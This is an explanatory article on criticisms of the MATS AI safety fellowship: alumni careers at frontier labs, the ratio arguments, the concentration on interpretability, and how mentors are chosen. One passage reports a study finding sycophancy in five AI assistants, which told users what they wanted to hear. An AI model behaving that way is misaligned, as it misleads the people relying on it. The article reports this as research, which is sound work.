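# Criticisms of MATS, the AI safety research fellowship, and its replies

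## What is MATS, and what are its critics worried about?

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. "ML" stands for machine learning, and "alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The program has offices in Berkeley, California, and in London. Each fellow (a "scholar" in older documents) spends about three months on a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who chooses the fellow and supervises the work. Some mentors work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some fellows later take jobs there, which is one reason the program has critics. Most of the criticism appears on LessWrong and the EA (Effective Altruism) Forum, two sites where people in AI safety argue in public,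 and MATS staff often reply there.

### What a fellow gets

For its twelve-week summer 2026 round, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. The computing budget covers the cost of experiments on language models, which require either rented processors or paid access to a company's model. Ryan Kidd, the program's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that fellows must justify their computing spending with an actual project and that most spend far less than the limit. Fellows are not MATS employees, and their stipends are grants from a third party.

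In a post for prospective applicants, MATS (2026) said that fellows use the early weeks to settle on a project with their mentor, then write a research plan, and present a poster at a symposium at the end. Mentors vary widely in how much they direct the work. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS told fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Each fellow also has a research manager, a member of MATS staff who checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects, and may coach the fellow on anything from productivity to job applications.

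About three quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months in a funded extension. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the first phase. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

The terms have since become more generous. For winter 2027, MATS offered $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing in the technical tracks. That monthly maximum is more than the computing allowance for the whole of summer 2026.

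### From five people to three rounds a year

The program began in late 2021 as a six-week trial under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), hence its early name, SERI MATS. The organizers, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, took people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety instead of holding open applications. According to SERI's announcement at the time, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger did all of the mentoring. For their last task, the participants each rewrote and expanded an existing forum post. Kidd was one of five people in the pilot and joined the leadership soon afterwards.

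MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes the first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. A year later, 60 fellows took part in the research phase, according to MATS's retrospective on that round. MATS's *Summer 2025* page records 98 fellows, 57 mentors and 115 applicants for mentor positions. MATS announced the summer 2026 round as its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and just over one in 2026, though many mentors now share a group of fellows.

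In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two rounds a year to three and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations. *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding* reported in 2024 that MATS had supported 213 fellows in total. If each round holds about a hundred people, MATS will now bring in more than that in a single year.

MATS publicly argues for its value by pointing to what its fellows do after the program. At the start of 2026, it reported a total of 446 fellows, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% having co-founded AI safety startups. Its examples of these startups include Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS."

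These are MATS's own figures, and they use fairly broad definitions. Kidd told his interviewer that the 80% includes independent researchers living on grants as well as people with ordinary jobs. "Startups" is also a loose term, and MATS's post for applicants used "organizations or research teams" instead.

The employment figure also now covers a different group of alumni. In its autumn 2026 call, MATS reported 80% for alumni who had graduated before 2025, and its current application page lists 75% for those who graduated before 2026. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field, because the later figure includes more recent graduates, who may still have been looking for work.

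### Safety work, capabilities work and the trouble with telling them apart

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Older MATS documents use the term "scaling labs." Much of these companies' work is capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. For example, an engineer who finds a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computing power is doing capabilities work, because the company can now train a stronger model for the same money.

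Safety work is meant to reduce the risks from AI systems. For example, MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, features a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. Meg Tong, a MATS fellow, wrote it with Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and others. They tested five leading AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. They also found that the people whose ratings developers use to train such assistants were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The sycophancy therefore came at least partly from the training method.

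Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of safety work that comes up most often in arguments about MATS, tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. Bilal Chughtai, another fellow, and his co-authors Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied very small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. (The turns of a square form a group, in which a quarter turn followed by a half turn makes a three-quarter turn.) The researchers worked out the networks' algorithm from their weights and outputs, and checked the answer by disabling parts of the network. Networks of different designs all used the same general algorithm, but the exact circuits, and the order in which they appeared during training, varied arbitrarily from one network to another.

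The definitions fit examples like these well enough, but they fit a safety team inside a frontier lab poorly. The standard illustration is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The researchers who developed RLHF meant it as safety work, a way to steer a model toward what its users want. It also turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which made them products that many people would use. In the same interview, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work" and drew a comparison to an airplane. Capabilities work improves the engine and safety work improves the steering, he said, but once passengers can trust the plane to land where they want to go, they board it and then want a faster engine.

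Suppose a lab's safety team makes its chatbot less sycophantic. The model becomes more truthful, but it also becomes a better product, and the revenue helps pay for the next, more powerful model. Anyone who judges the team by its purpose will count its members as safety researchers, while someone who judges it by its effect on the company may not. MATS bases its 80% figure on the field alumni work in, not on their employer, so a critic can accept the figure and still object to what it includes.

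### How one program can shape a field

When Kidd finished his physics doctorate and wanted to move into AI safety, he found hardly any established routes into the field. There are many more programs now, but he still describes MATS as the biggest for technical research, and its influence extends well beyond the places it offers. In a post about its winter 2024–25 round, MATS said that its staff select advisors, the advisors select mentors, the mentors select fellows, and the fellows often select their own projects.

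A mentor leads a "stream," a group of projects built around a research agenda, which is a line of research with its own theory of how it would make AI safer. Applicants apply to particular streams, and mentors rank the applicants they would like. Some mentors assign the topic and others leave it fairly open, but in both cases the choice of mentors largely determines what a hundred or so new researchers will work on. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has worked with about sixty MATS fellows.

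A mentor's influence often lasts into a fellow's first job. Kidd said that a reference from a senior researcher helps make a fellow employable in a field that places great weight on trusted references. According to the Anthropic stream's description on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, its participants often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Some alumni return as mentors, so the choice of fellows in one round can affect who chooses new fellows a few years later. Hobbhahn, for example, was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23 and has since supervised fellows.

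### The criticisms

Critics most often complain that MATS supplies frontier labs with skilled staff and a reputation for taking safety seriously, and that some of the research it supports makes AI systems more powerful, regardless of the researchers' intentions.

Other critics say MATS has steered too many newcomers into a few research agendas, especially mechanistic interpretability, and into one social community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people tend to share assumptions about what the problem is.

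Some critics think MATS trains more junior researchers than the field can employ or supervise. Others think the choice of people matters more than the number, and that MATS picks the wrong ones.

MATS raised several of these points itself. In May 2023, when a round was about half the size it reached in summer 2026, MATS published a post by Kidd called *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo had already argued against building a mass movement in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality.

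Kidd listed three charges against programs that try to grow the field quickly:

- They produce more aspiring alignment researchers than there are jobs or training places.
- They add to the hype around AI and encourage talented people who end up doing capabilities work.
- They dilute the field's "epistemics," the forums' word for how well a community reasons, by bringing in too many people who are naive or who defer too readily to others.

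He called these "real and important concerns" and gave MATS's reply to each. His list did not include concentration on a few agendas, but the worry about deference is closely related, because a fellow who defers to a mentor will probably also adopt the mentor's agenda.

### What there is to go on

Most of the criticism consists of posts and comment threads. Their writers often know the field firsthand, and some have been through MATS or hired from it, but they offer mainly argument and anecdote.

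Most of the numbers come from MATS, which publishes detailed retrospectives on its rounds. These rely heavily on the opinions of the people involved. For winter 2023–24, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they had evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference. This is a forecast by the people who had picked and supervised those fellows. Self-reports can also be skewed. When MATS asked the summer 2023 fellows how much its coaching had been worth to them, the average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750, so a few high answers must have pulled the average up.

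In its alumni survey, MATS let graduates choose the category that described their current work. This is unproblematic for most of them, but graduates on a lab's safety team were classifying work that MATS and its critics disagree about how to classify.

There is little independent measurement of MATS's impact. Outsiders can count fellows' papers and citations, which shows that other researchers notice the work but not whether it made any AI system safer. Well-informed observers also tend to have ties to the program. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, told his listeners that he had donated to MATS and that it sponsors his podcast. It is harder still to determine what the fellows would have done without MATS. That would require following a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, but the published employment figures cover only the people who got in.

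## Does MATS supply frontier AI companies and speed up capabilities work?

People who say that MATS supplies the frontier labs may be referring to any of three career paths. Some alumni take capabilities jobs. Others take safety jobs inside the labs, which critics think helps the labs or makes researchers less willing to warn the public. Some people who started their careers in AI safety have also founded companies that sell training material to the labs.

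### Alumni in capabilities jobs

The most detailed figures come from a survey of alumni from the first four rounds, which ran from the 2021–22 pilot to summer 2023. MATS surveyed them in early and mid-2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on the control of untrustworthy AI, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

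MATS first published a figure of 7%, based on five people. In an erratum, MATS explained that two of the five had not finished the program within the period the survey covered, and that two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting the two late responses would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this figure would also be misleading, because several other alumni had answered late.

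Two of the three remaining people worked on pretraining at Anthropic, though one of them also did alignment work there. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and almost anyone would call it capabilities work. The third person described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would not call capabilities work.

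Earlier in 2024, Kidd had put the figure at 3.7% of surveyed alumni. He added that one of them had joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as they could. With so few respondents, one person changes the percentage by more than a point. About 85 alumni did not answer the 2024 survey, and those who had left for capabilities jobs may have been less willing to tell a safety program. If eight of the 85 had such jobs, the share among all alumni would be nearly 6%.

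In 2026, a MATS staff member wrote in a comment thread that long-run career data showed an 8:1 ratio of alumni in safety roles to alumni in capabilities roles. That ratio is much lower than in the 2024 survey, in which 56 alumni did alignment work, including independent researchers, and one worked on capabilities. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS reported at the start of 2026, then 8:1 would put about 10% in capabilities, or about 45 of its 446 fellows. The staff member gave no counts or definitions. The ratios may differ because alumni moved into capabilities work over the years, or because the newer data include people who didn't answer the survey.

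*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, provides a rough outside check. Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety and that about 4.5%, or some 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He judged by eye who counted as working in safety, and he found people through LinkedIn, so he missed anyone who didn't list their fellowship there. He gave no separate lab figure for MATS, but if all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its alumni in his sample. His estimate is therefore compatible with the 10% implied by the 8:1 ratio, but also with a much lower share.

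### Would they have gone there anyway?

MATS's main reply to the concern that its fellows take capabilities jobs comes from its May 2023 post on "mass movement building." MATS argued that most fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning regardless. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also said that it advertised mainly where people already worried about AI risk, and that it deliberately made itself less attractive than an industry internship by paying less, asking applicants to engage with hard questions about AI safety, and requiring some background reading.

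This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MATS creates new machine learning researchers, but a weaker one to the charge that it supplies the frontier labs in particular. A physicist who would have joined an obscure software company may leave the program with a reference and friends at Anthropic. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognize, both of which are also useful on a capabilities team.

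The argument also limits the credit MATS can take. In a forum comment, Kidd, the program's chief executive since 2026, said that MATS emphasizes accelerating researchers over converting them. He thinks its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, many fellows were already heading for safety work, and MATS saved them time and improved the quality of their work.

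In the 2023 post, MATS estimated that adding one median fellow to safety would make up for adding five to ten median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation." It thought a round was "very unlikely" to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. At an 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, a round of 60 would eventually produce six or seven capabilities researchers. The comparison with a median capabilities researcher also doesn't fit the alumni whose jobs are known, because a member of Anthropic's pretraining team is working on some of the most powerful models in the world.

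### Safety jobs at the labs

The 2024 survey did not show how many alumni held safety jobs at frontier labs. When a reader asked, a MATS staff member replied that people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control," and that some had also chosen capabilities. The staff member said MATS was looking up where each graduate worked and would share the results separately. MATS's call for summer 2026 applicants gave only the combined figure for safety and security.

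MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. The results table puts 50% to 100% of alumni at frontier labs, depending on the cohort, but does not define the term. It also puts 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations, so the two categories must overlap heavily, and neither gives a usable count of lab staff.

The labs clearly recruit from MATS, but people disagree about whether this is good. In August 2025, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's own fellowship, "alongside MATS," was probably its main source of recruits for safety roles.

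This question came up in 2024, after MATS published its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 round. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had topped a survey of fellows' career interests. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, thought most fellows could do more good elsewhere. He suggested the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, METR (a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities), or new organizations.

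Kidd replied that MATS had run the survey to decide whom to invite to a career fair, so it revealed little about who might start something new. Most fellows in that round were also working on research agendas whose leading teams were at the labs. Many liked the idea of working at a government institute but wanted to continue their current research.

Akash thought this explanation left out MATS's own part in the outcome, since its choice of mentors and fellows shapes what the fellows are interested in. He added that the labs are popular and pay well, so they need much less help with recruiting than governments do. He thought MATS should at least consider whether training staff for the labs was the best use of the program. Kidd answered that MATS had tried to recruit more governance mentors but had found few available.

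Nanda, who acknowledged that his job at Google DeepMind biased him, defended the labs' safety teams. He argued that whoever builds human-level AI needs an excellent alignment team, and that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought that the labs were better places for beginners to learn engineering, and he was skeptical of inexperienced researchers founding organizations. But he agreed that it would be bad if fellows wanted to join capabilities teams.

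The argument from model access is weaker for some fields than for others. In the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that researchers outside the labs were doing world-class interpretability work on models behind the frontier, since current second-tier models are about as capable as the best earlier ones. He thought access mattered more for research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Kidd also called the race between the labs "very reckless." He could see a safety case for a company staying close to the frontier with a safer product, because regulators could then require other companies to match it. But he thought companies were at the frontier mainly to make money.

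Some safety jobs exist only inside the labs. Drawing on interviews MATS held in late 2025, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* distinguishes researchers who explore new safety ideas from staff who build those ideas into products. The product staff have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study that work, and it is the safety work hardest to separate from making a better product.

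### Can mentors vouch for fellows' motives?

In the 2024 thread, Kidd also argued that fellows were not going to the labs mainly for money or status. MATS had asked mentors to rate each fellow's "value alignment," meaning how strongly the fellow was motivated by reducing AI risk. The median score was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored 6 or more. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by AI risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient.

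A commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them, and so had made the career choice in question themselves. A MATS staff member responded that lab mentors gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or above, while other mentors gave an average of 8.0 and rated 90% that high. Of the fellows who scored 5 or below, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. The staff member concluded that lab mentors were stricter judges or had less motivated fellows to begin with, and probably both.

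The critic thought the second explanation much more likely, and suspected that lab mentors would prove somewhat worse judges once MATS allowed for the difference. These scores can't settle the question because each mentor rated only their own fellows. Lab mentors and outside mentors would have to rate the same people.

A sincere researcher can still do work that mostly benefits an employer, so even a perfect score would not resolve the larger worry. Kidd partly accepted this. He sympathized with the concern that well-meaning young researchers might lose their values at a lab or find it hard to speak out, and said MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture in labs.

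### Habryka's charge

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, made a harsher version of the case in 2025. Kidd had argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field needed more founders to grow. Habryka replied that growing the field mostly meant "shoveling talent into" the frontier labs. He wrote that jobs there had pressured huge numbers of people to understate how dangerous AI is and how hard it will be to make it safe.

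Habryka also doubted that the research had achieved much. He thought Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as likely to be safe at superhuman scale as anything Anthropic was building. If he is right, the large safety teams at Western labs have made little difference to the most important problem, which is making superhuman models safe. But this is his judgment, and nobody can test it yet.

Kidd answered that the labs' rapid growth was bad for the world, but that it would be worse if safety talent failed to keep up. He wanted to lower the "alignment tax," the extra expense or lost performance from making a system safe, because a company is more likely to adopt safety measures when the tax is low. He did not think Anthropic's safety work was worthless, and he wanted more people working on safeguards for more dangerous models, both there and at the company behind Kimi. In this reply, he responded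 to the claim that the research is useless, but not to the claim that lab jobs make people less candid.

There is little evidence on candor. In the August 2025 thread about Anthropic's own fellowship, one critic compared safety researchers at AI companies to scientists at a tobacco company, who might sincerely believe in their work while the company's money biased their judgment. A defender replied that many lab researchers, unlike tobacco scientists, had spent years in a community focused on the dangers of AI before they were hired. The critic thought this no longer described the average participant in MATS or Anthropic's program.

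In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs, though he was not writing about MATS.

### Companies that sell to the labs

Habryka also wrote that if the field simply encourages young people to start AI safety organizations, they will usually end up building vaguely safety-related reinforcement learning environments and selling them to big labs. In such an environment, a model practices a simulated task, such as a software project with automatic tests, and receives a score. Labs use these environments to make models more capable. Habryka guessed that these companies made things worse, but said he was not confident.

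Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, against about 150 organizations that promoted safety. His count covers the whole field and doesn't show how many of the founders, if any, came through MATS. It also gives every organization equal weight, though one successful supplier to the labs could easily have more effect than dozens of small nonprofits. Habryka replied that these environments had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years.

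### The argument from ratios

MATS's defenders often argue that an extra researcher matters more to safety, which has few people, than to capabilities work, which has so many that a few more hardly matter. A commenter in the 2026 thread illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the totals would become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

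In the simplest model, this is an improvement. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work to build. Without the additional people, the system arrives after ten years, and safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work by then. With them, it arrives about half a year sooner, but safety researchers have done about 14,300. If only the total amount of safety work matters, the world is safer. But some work depends on calendar time, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties, or running experiments that must wait for earlier results, and there is about half a year less for it.

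Improving the ratio is also a very easy test to pass. A program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety could improve the capabilities-to-safety ratio from 10:1 to 9.9:1, but hardly anyone would call it a successful safety program.

Counting people also hides the few who matter most. Another commenter noted that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to build the field, and that including them might make the overall record of those efforts strongly negative. Others replied that anyone who counts those harms must also credit the same efforts with the wider movement that takes AI risk seriously.

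The ratio's usefulness also depends on whether its labels are accurate. For example, at 8:1, about 89 of every 100 alumni work in safety and 11 in capabilities. Suppose a share *f* of the 89 actually help capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities hire does, and each of the others offsets *k* capabilities hires. The effects cancel out when *k* × 89 × (1 − *f*) = 11 + 89 × *f*.

| Capabilities hires offset by one safety hire (*k*) | Share of "safety" hires helping capabilities at which the total turns negative (*f*) |
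|---|---|
| 1 | about 44% |
| 5 | about 81% |
| 10 | about 90% |
| 100 | about 99% |

The rows for 5 and 10 use MATS's 2023 exchange rate. The last row uses the newer view of the staff member who gave the 8:1 ratio. That person thought one new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy."

The 11 people in openly capabilities jobs therefore matter much less than the value of the work the other 89 do, especially at frontier labs. One commenter argued that work which makes today's models reliable, but won't carry over to much more powerful ones, should count as capabilities work. Someone who counts every safety job at a lab that way, and who thinks a safety hire does no more good than a capabilities hire does harm, would judge MATS harmful if labs employed more than about 44% of its alumni who work in safety. Clay found that most fellowship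 alumni in AI safety work for nonprofits, which would put the labs' share below half. But that result covers all nine programs, including several that focus on policy, and the share for MATS could be above or below 44%.

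## Has MATS concentrated the field on a few research agendas and one community?

Mentors largely decide what fellows work on, and critics have accused MATS of using its choice of mentors to push people into mechanistic interpretability and, more recently, into any kind of experiment on language models, at the expense of theory and policy. Critics also worry that fellows who spend months in the same social circle in Berkeley will come to share its assumptions.

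### What fellows have worked on

The table gives figures for a rough comparison of three rounds in 2023 and 2024. Evaluations are tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies, and demonstrations show such behavior to people who might doubt it. Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage an untrustworthy one could do.

| Round | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
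|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (final projects) | about 20%, mechanistic only | about 33% | – |
| Winter 2023–24 (fellows' research) | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 (plan) | 35% | 17% | 27% |

The rise from a fifth to 44% probably overstates the change, because the first figure covers only mechanistic interpretability and the later ones cover all interpretability research. The share also depends on what one counts. MATS reported that 52% of presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability research, presumably because some projects on other subjects used it too.

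The cut planned for summer 2024 also applied only to interpretability's share of fellows, which was to fall from 44% to 35%. Mentors evaluated 56 fellows in the winter round, so 44% was about 25 people. MATS had about 90 fellows the following summer, so 35% would be about 32. MATS therefore planned to train more interpretability researchers than before, while other fields grew faster.

MATS has since changed its categories again. In winter 2024–25, interpretability was one of five tracks for mentors. There are now seven tracks, and interpretability is part of the empirical track, along with control, oversight, evaluations and several other fields. MATS calls this its largest track and defines it by its method, running machine learning experiments. The size of the tracks therefore no longer shows how much of the program's research is interpretability.

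### The dispute over interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), the best-known attack on the popularity of interpretability, reviewed the ways the research was supposed to make AI safer. One hope was that researchers could list all the features a model represents and look for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël objected that danger depends on how the parts of a system work together. A network with a part that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognize guns.

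He also thought that interpretability was far from being able to detect a deceptive model, and that ordinary prompting would probably expose deception first. A better understanding of how models work could also help companies build more powerful ones. He still wanted some people to do this research, but thought far too many beginners were choosing it.

His evidence came mostly from other programs. At ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, another AI safety organization, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. He gave no project count for MATS, but said its interpretability streams were among the most competitive, and that applicants who tried hard and failed to get in often lost motivation. He admitted he had steered too many people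 toward interpretability himself.

A commenter who had run that round of ARENA, and had then joined Neel Nanda's stream at MATS, disputed what the count meant. They said the final projects were intended to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants had gravitated toward interpretability because they spent so much time around people doing interesting work in it. This is a fair defense of ARENA, but it also supports part of the criticism, because if beginners pick a subject based on the people around them, the choice of mentors matters a great deal.

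Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has also mentored at MATS, defended interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. He thought it was wrong to demand a detailed account of its uses in advance, since Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy that way. But when it came to how many junior researchers work on interpretability, he agreed that "people are probably overweighting it." Charbel-Raphaël replied that the Galileo argument could be used to justify almost any research program. Ngo thought that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no equally promising alternative, and that critics would do better to make a solid case for one.

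Another commenter had made similar criticisms during MATS 5.0, the winter 2023–24 round, when by their estimate between a third and a half of projects were in mechanistic interpretability. They thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability who lacked the skills to judge whether it was useful. They credited MATS with moving away from this afterward, though they weren't sure how the change came about.

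The research has also changed. In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël said some of its claims were now wrong and that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, but he stood by its view of the field's priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Nanda and seven co-authors, describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve safety problems directly and to measure its progress by experiment.

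Nanda's MATS stream has followed. According to its description for the summer 2026 round, a project may consist only of reading and editing a model's written reasoning. So an interpretability fellow may be doing work that Charbel-Raphaël recommended in 2023 as an alternative to interpretability.

### How MATS chose its mentors

In summer 2023, the program's leaders reviewed prospective mentors themselves. Ryan Kidd said afterward that they had turned down only about two of the people who offered. By winter 2024–25, 87 people had applied to mentor and had asked for a total of 223 fellows, in a round planned for 80. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they brought in outside advisors:

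1. They drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and ended up with 12. The advisors worked at safety nonprofits, frontier labs' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
2. Each advisor rated applicants out of ten, mostly within their own field, and suggested how many fellows each should have. The median applicant received four reviews.
3. MATS averaged the ratings, allowing for conflicts of interest and for how confident each advisor was. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone who scored 7 or more.
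4. It also took some applicants who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to correct for possible bias among the advisors. In neglected fields, it paid special attention to the advisors who specialized in them.

MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, and relatively many of those working on evaluations or on oversight and control. But interpretability mentors then received more fellows than their numbers would suggest, and governance mentors received fewer. The list of mentors therefore shows only part of the program's concentration. Counting mentors can give a very different picture from counting fellows, since one mentor reported having ten fellows in winter 2023–24.

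The advisors have a lot of influence in this system, but MATS at first did not name them. It argued that advisors would be more honest if they did not have to fear public backlash, as in anonymous peer review. A critic replied that general statistics, such as how many advisors had worked at a frontier lab, gave outsiders almost nothing to check. The critic suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, and added that anonymous peer review is fairly new to science and does not have a great record.

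MATS later named some of its advisors for that round and for summer 2025. Readers can look up their views and employers, but the individual ratings remain private, so outsiders still can't tell whether a field has few mentors because few good people applied or because the advisors had a low opinion of it.

### Too many experiments?

As the argument about interpretability died down, critics turned to the broader complaint that MATS favors experimental machine learning over theory. An early open letter to SERI MATS had made a similar point, arguing that machine learning engineering experience was of little use to alignment researchers unless they wanted to do mechanistic interpretability. Its writer, who had spent ten years as an engineer, thought people could learn the relevant lessons faster by reading about other engineers' mistakes.

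A commenter called this "incredibly wrong," arguing that engineering teaches people to think concretely about complex systems and that quick experiments make it harder to stay mistaken. Another reply pointed out that MATS was partly meant to supply people to organizations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic. The letter's writer accepted that someone who joins a team with a settled agenda has less need for philosophy of science, but said that independent researchers and founders, whom MATS was also training, have to work out their own strategy.

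A reader raised a similar objection to the summer 2023 figures, arguing that evaluations and mechanistic interpretability should have had perhaps half their share or less, because MATS seemed to prefer projects with quick, clear feedback to more speculative ones. Kidd answered that MATS was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning work on systems broadly like today's. He thought projects that "touch reality" often had the highest expected value, and said MATS backed speculative work mainly as a hedge. That round included work on cooperation between AI systems and on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are.

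Kidd also said that funders' preferences partly shaped MATS's choice of mentors, and that he was looking for other funders so that MATS could support more speculative work. He largely agreed with the funders' priorities, but some of the concentration that critics attribute to MATS may have started with its funders.

In 2025, a commenter compared the mentors in an early round, probably MATS 3.0, with those in a recent one. The early round had six mentors working on the principles of agency, including John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares. The recent one listed five under "agency," but two worked on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks independently) and one on AI consciousness and welfare. Only the other two were doing research like the earlier mentors', although the program had grown. The commenter called this "streetlighting," after the joke about a man who looks for his keys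 under a lamp because the light is better there.

A defender of MATS replied that mentors increasingly want to do empirical work, and that MATS should let them decide what kind of fellows they need. The defender argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that good alignment research now often requires complicated training setups. The field does seem to have moved toward empirical work. A LessWrong writer who advises applicants to programs like MATS has estimated that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do it.

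But critics pointed out that senior researchers have had more ideas than time for years. If mentors hold similar beliefs, they will tend to propose similar projects, and the field may benefit more from newcomers who can tell when a direction is not worth pursuing. The defender later conceded that mentors probably choose people who will finish the current project and think less about the longer term. Following the field is also somewhat circular, because MATS trains so many of the field's future mentors.

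MATS still supports theoretical research. In summer 2026, it offered a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and sought fellows with both mathematical and philosophical skill. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, recruited mathematicians to work on a theory of how neural networks produce their behavior. These streams are alternatives to running experiments, though a handful of them among 100 mentors would still be a small share.

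A former fellow who took part in MATS 4.0 and 8.0 complained instead that the program had no research direction of its own. They wondered what would happen if someone as opinionated as Soares took charge. They guessed that such a leader would remove 80% of the mentors and keep only 10 to 20 fellows, but weren't sure this would work. That program would be much more concentrated than the present one, though on different ideas.

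### The missing policy researchers

Akash, the AI policy researcher who had objected to fellows' preference for lab jobs, also wanted MATS to add many more mentors in governance, which covers the laws, institutions and international agreements that might reduce AI risk. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, which planned to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance or on technical questions directly relevant to it. He said that if he ran MATS, he would seriously consider a similar split.

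Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors. For summer 2023 it approached seven governance researchers, and one was interested. Another attempt that winter had little success. For the two rounds after that it approached 25 and asked them to spread the word, and seven more researchers expressed interest. Four governance mentors were confirmed for summer 2024. Kidd thought that ERA, GovAI, RAND and other programs were already making good use of the available people, and said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would try to support many of its mentors.

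This explains 2023 and early 2024 convincingly, and programs can sensibly divide the work without all having the same mix. It explains winter 2024–25 less well, because MATS had governance mentors then but gave them disproportionately few fellows.

By summer 2026, MATS had one track for policy and strategy and another for technical governance. That autumn it added biosecurity and founding tracks and invited applications from people with backgrounds in national security, US-China relations or nuclear policy. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a stream in the winter 2027 founding track led by Oliver Habryka, one of the program's harshest critics.

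### Does MATS differ from its peers?

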